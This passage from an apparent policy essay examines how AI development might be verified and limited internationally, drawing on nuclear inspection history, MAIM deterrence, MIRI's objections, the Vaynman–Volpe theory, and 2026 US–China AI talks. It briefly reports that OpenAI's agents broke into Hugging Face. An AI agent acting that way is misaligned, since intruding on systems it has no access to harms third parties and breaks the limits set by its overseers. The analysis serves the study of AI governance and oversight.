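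An AI inspectorate could copy Blix's rule and tell governments only whether a laboratory was complying. The rule would be harder to enforce, because an inspector might remember a training method and pass it on. Inspectors who worked permanently for an international body would have less reason to do that than experts on loan from a rival government.

### The reactor in Syria

In March 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs of a nearly finished nuclear reactor inside a building in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor. Syria had not declared it to the IAEA. American analysts agreed that it was a reactor but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they couldn't find a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. President Bush proposed exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria give it up under IAEA supervision. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, thought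 this would let Syria delay. On September 6 Israeli jets destroyed the building.

Israel said nothing in public, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. The silence also helped Syria hide the evidence. Syrian workers cleared the site and put up a new building before the United States briefed the IAEA in April 2008. Inspectors got a single visit that June and found traces of processed uranium. They did not conclude until May 2011 that the original building had very likely been a reactor, and questions about related sites remained open for years.

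The strike achieved Olmert's aim, and the reactor never ran, but it also destroyed the best evidence of what Syria had been doing. Israel had unusually good intelligence on the building. A government that bombed an AI laboratory on weaker evidence might never learn whether it had been right, and its rival could claim that the laboratory had been designing medicines.

### Whether threats lead to inspection

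Hendrycks and Khoja argue that spying and threats can develop into an agreed system. Governments won't hurry to adopt verification without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage would give them one. A wary government also wouldn't accept a voluntary halt unless it could detect violations and stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore call the tools of MAIM "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". Governments would at first rely on satellites and hackers to check compliance, and could later add measures such as inspection of data centers.

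MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs access to detect a recursion, and the threat is supposed to win that access. It adds that a state would have to scrutinize any transparency it gained by coercion before trusting it. A government forced to open its laboratories will be tempted to keep the most important ones hidden, so its rival would still need spies to check.

The history of satellites supports half of Hendrycks and Khoja's argument, since spying did come first and agreed rules developed around it. But the Soviets accepted satellites because they had their own and both governments wanted to limit an expensive arms race, not because the United States had threatened to sabotage Soviet missile factories. Iraq in 2002 is a better example of a threat that produced inspection, but that threat required an army preparing to invade.

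MIRI's objection is strongest against red lines that only an insider could see and much weaker against those visible from orbit, which suggests proceeding in stages. The United States and China could begin by declaring every AI data center above 100 megawatts, since Epoch AI can easily miss those below roughly that size. They would promise not to disguise these sites, and a commission like the one of 1972 would take questions about any that looked undeclared. Inspectors might later count the chips at a few sites, and only after that ask what the chips were doing.

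At first, any threat would apply to large undeclared sites instead of recursion. A government that makes advanced chips or controls their supply could threaten to stop selling them rather than threaten sabotage. This is a milder version of MIRI's proposal for earlier red lines, because large data centers would remain legal as long as their owners declared them.

This plan is weak because what each side can see is only a proxy for what it wants to limit. The 1972 freeze limited launchers, so both superpowers put more warheads on each missile and added thousands over the next decade. A limit on data centers would similarly push developers to get more out of each chip, and a company could begin a recursion inside a properly declared site. The first stage would mostly help each side know where to look, which is useful but falls well short of what MAIM needs to enforce its red line.

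### When a technology is too revealing to inspect

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that the later stages would come. Their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues applies to AI a theory they developed from the history of 24 weapons technologies. The theory considers how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and businesses use it. If the uses look alike, outsiders need a closer look to catch cheating, but that closer look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used.

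| | Narrow use, so inspection reveals little else | Wide use, so inspection reveals a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: agreement is easiest | Warships and tanks: states rely on intelligence or tightly limited visits |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Nuclear material: states need close inspection and can tolerate it | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites: the "dead zone" |

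The theory gives a further explanation for 1972. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviets used the same rockets and launch pads for missiles and for space flight. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open pads, which made the missiles easier to recognize. Cameras had also improved, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections.

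Nuclear inspection works because inspectors can check that a country isn't building a bomb without learning much about its military. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They accepted inspection anyway, partly because a visit to a power station would reassure Moscow while revealing little about the West German army.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They think an "IAEA for AI" would fail for general-purpose models because inspectors would need to see algorithms and training data, which might reveal weapons systems and trade secrets. They instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI easier to recognize, for instance with digital watermarks or separate chips, and would supply it only to buyers who followed the same rules. Companies might join to avoid losing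 customers. American chemical firms backed the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they stood to lose $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets.

The cartel would do little about superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe say that it could work only if the first state to reach AGI didn't gain an advantage large enough to eliminate its rivals, but MAIM's proponents expect that state to gain such an advantage. A recursion would also be dangerous whether an army or a chatbot company ran it, so a label on military systems would leave out dangerous civilian ones.

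For the same reason, their theory may be too pessimistic about a limit on computing power. An inspector can count chips without knowing whether their use is military or civilian. Vaynman and Volpe also left technologies that mainly support other weapons, such as microprocessors, out of their 24 cases. They regard AI as a technology of this kind, so their prediction about it is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Of the problems they predict, disclosure is the hardest to avoid. Counting chips reveals little, but checking for a recursion means reading research plans and agents' logs, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

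### Moves toward agreed methods

People inside the companies have begun to ask for these methods. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on July 28, 2026, by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown rather than an immediate one, and said the tools for it don't yet exist.

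The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training, and that Sam Altman later said the world might have to pace AI development. In September a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the laboratories to negotiate among themselves a pacing framework that third parties could verify. Companies could probably agree on a framework faster than governments, but a deal among American companies would not reassure them about China.

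The American and Chinese governments made a start after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, when they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement about "Super Intelligence" and a Chinese one about AI. The terms differ because President Trump rebranded AI as "Super Intelligence", but negotiators who wanted to limit superintelligence in the usual sense would have to resolve the difference.

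Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping that promise, because a satellite can't show whether an officer read a computer's recommendation before approving it.

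The incident channel is more practical because it covers what AI systems do, not what each country may build, so neither country has to open its laboratories to inspectors. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company, Washington could warn Beijing before investigators there blamed the NSA. But as of mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also gives warning only after something has gone wrong, which may be too late for a superintelligence project.

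The closest Cold War parallel is a September 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents and signs of interference with their warning systems. They signed the missile treaties eight months later, but they had already been negotiating them for nearly two years when they made the 1971 agreement. The United States and China have announced no talks on limiting AI projects or on how each may observe the other's.
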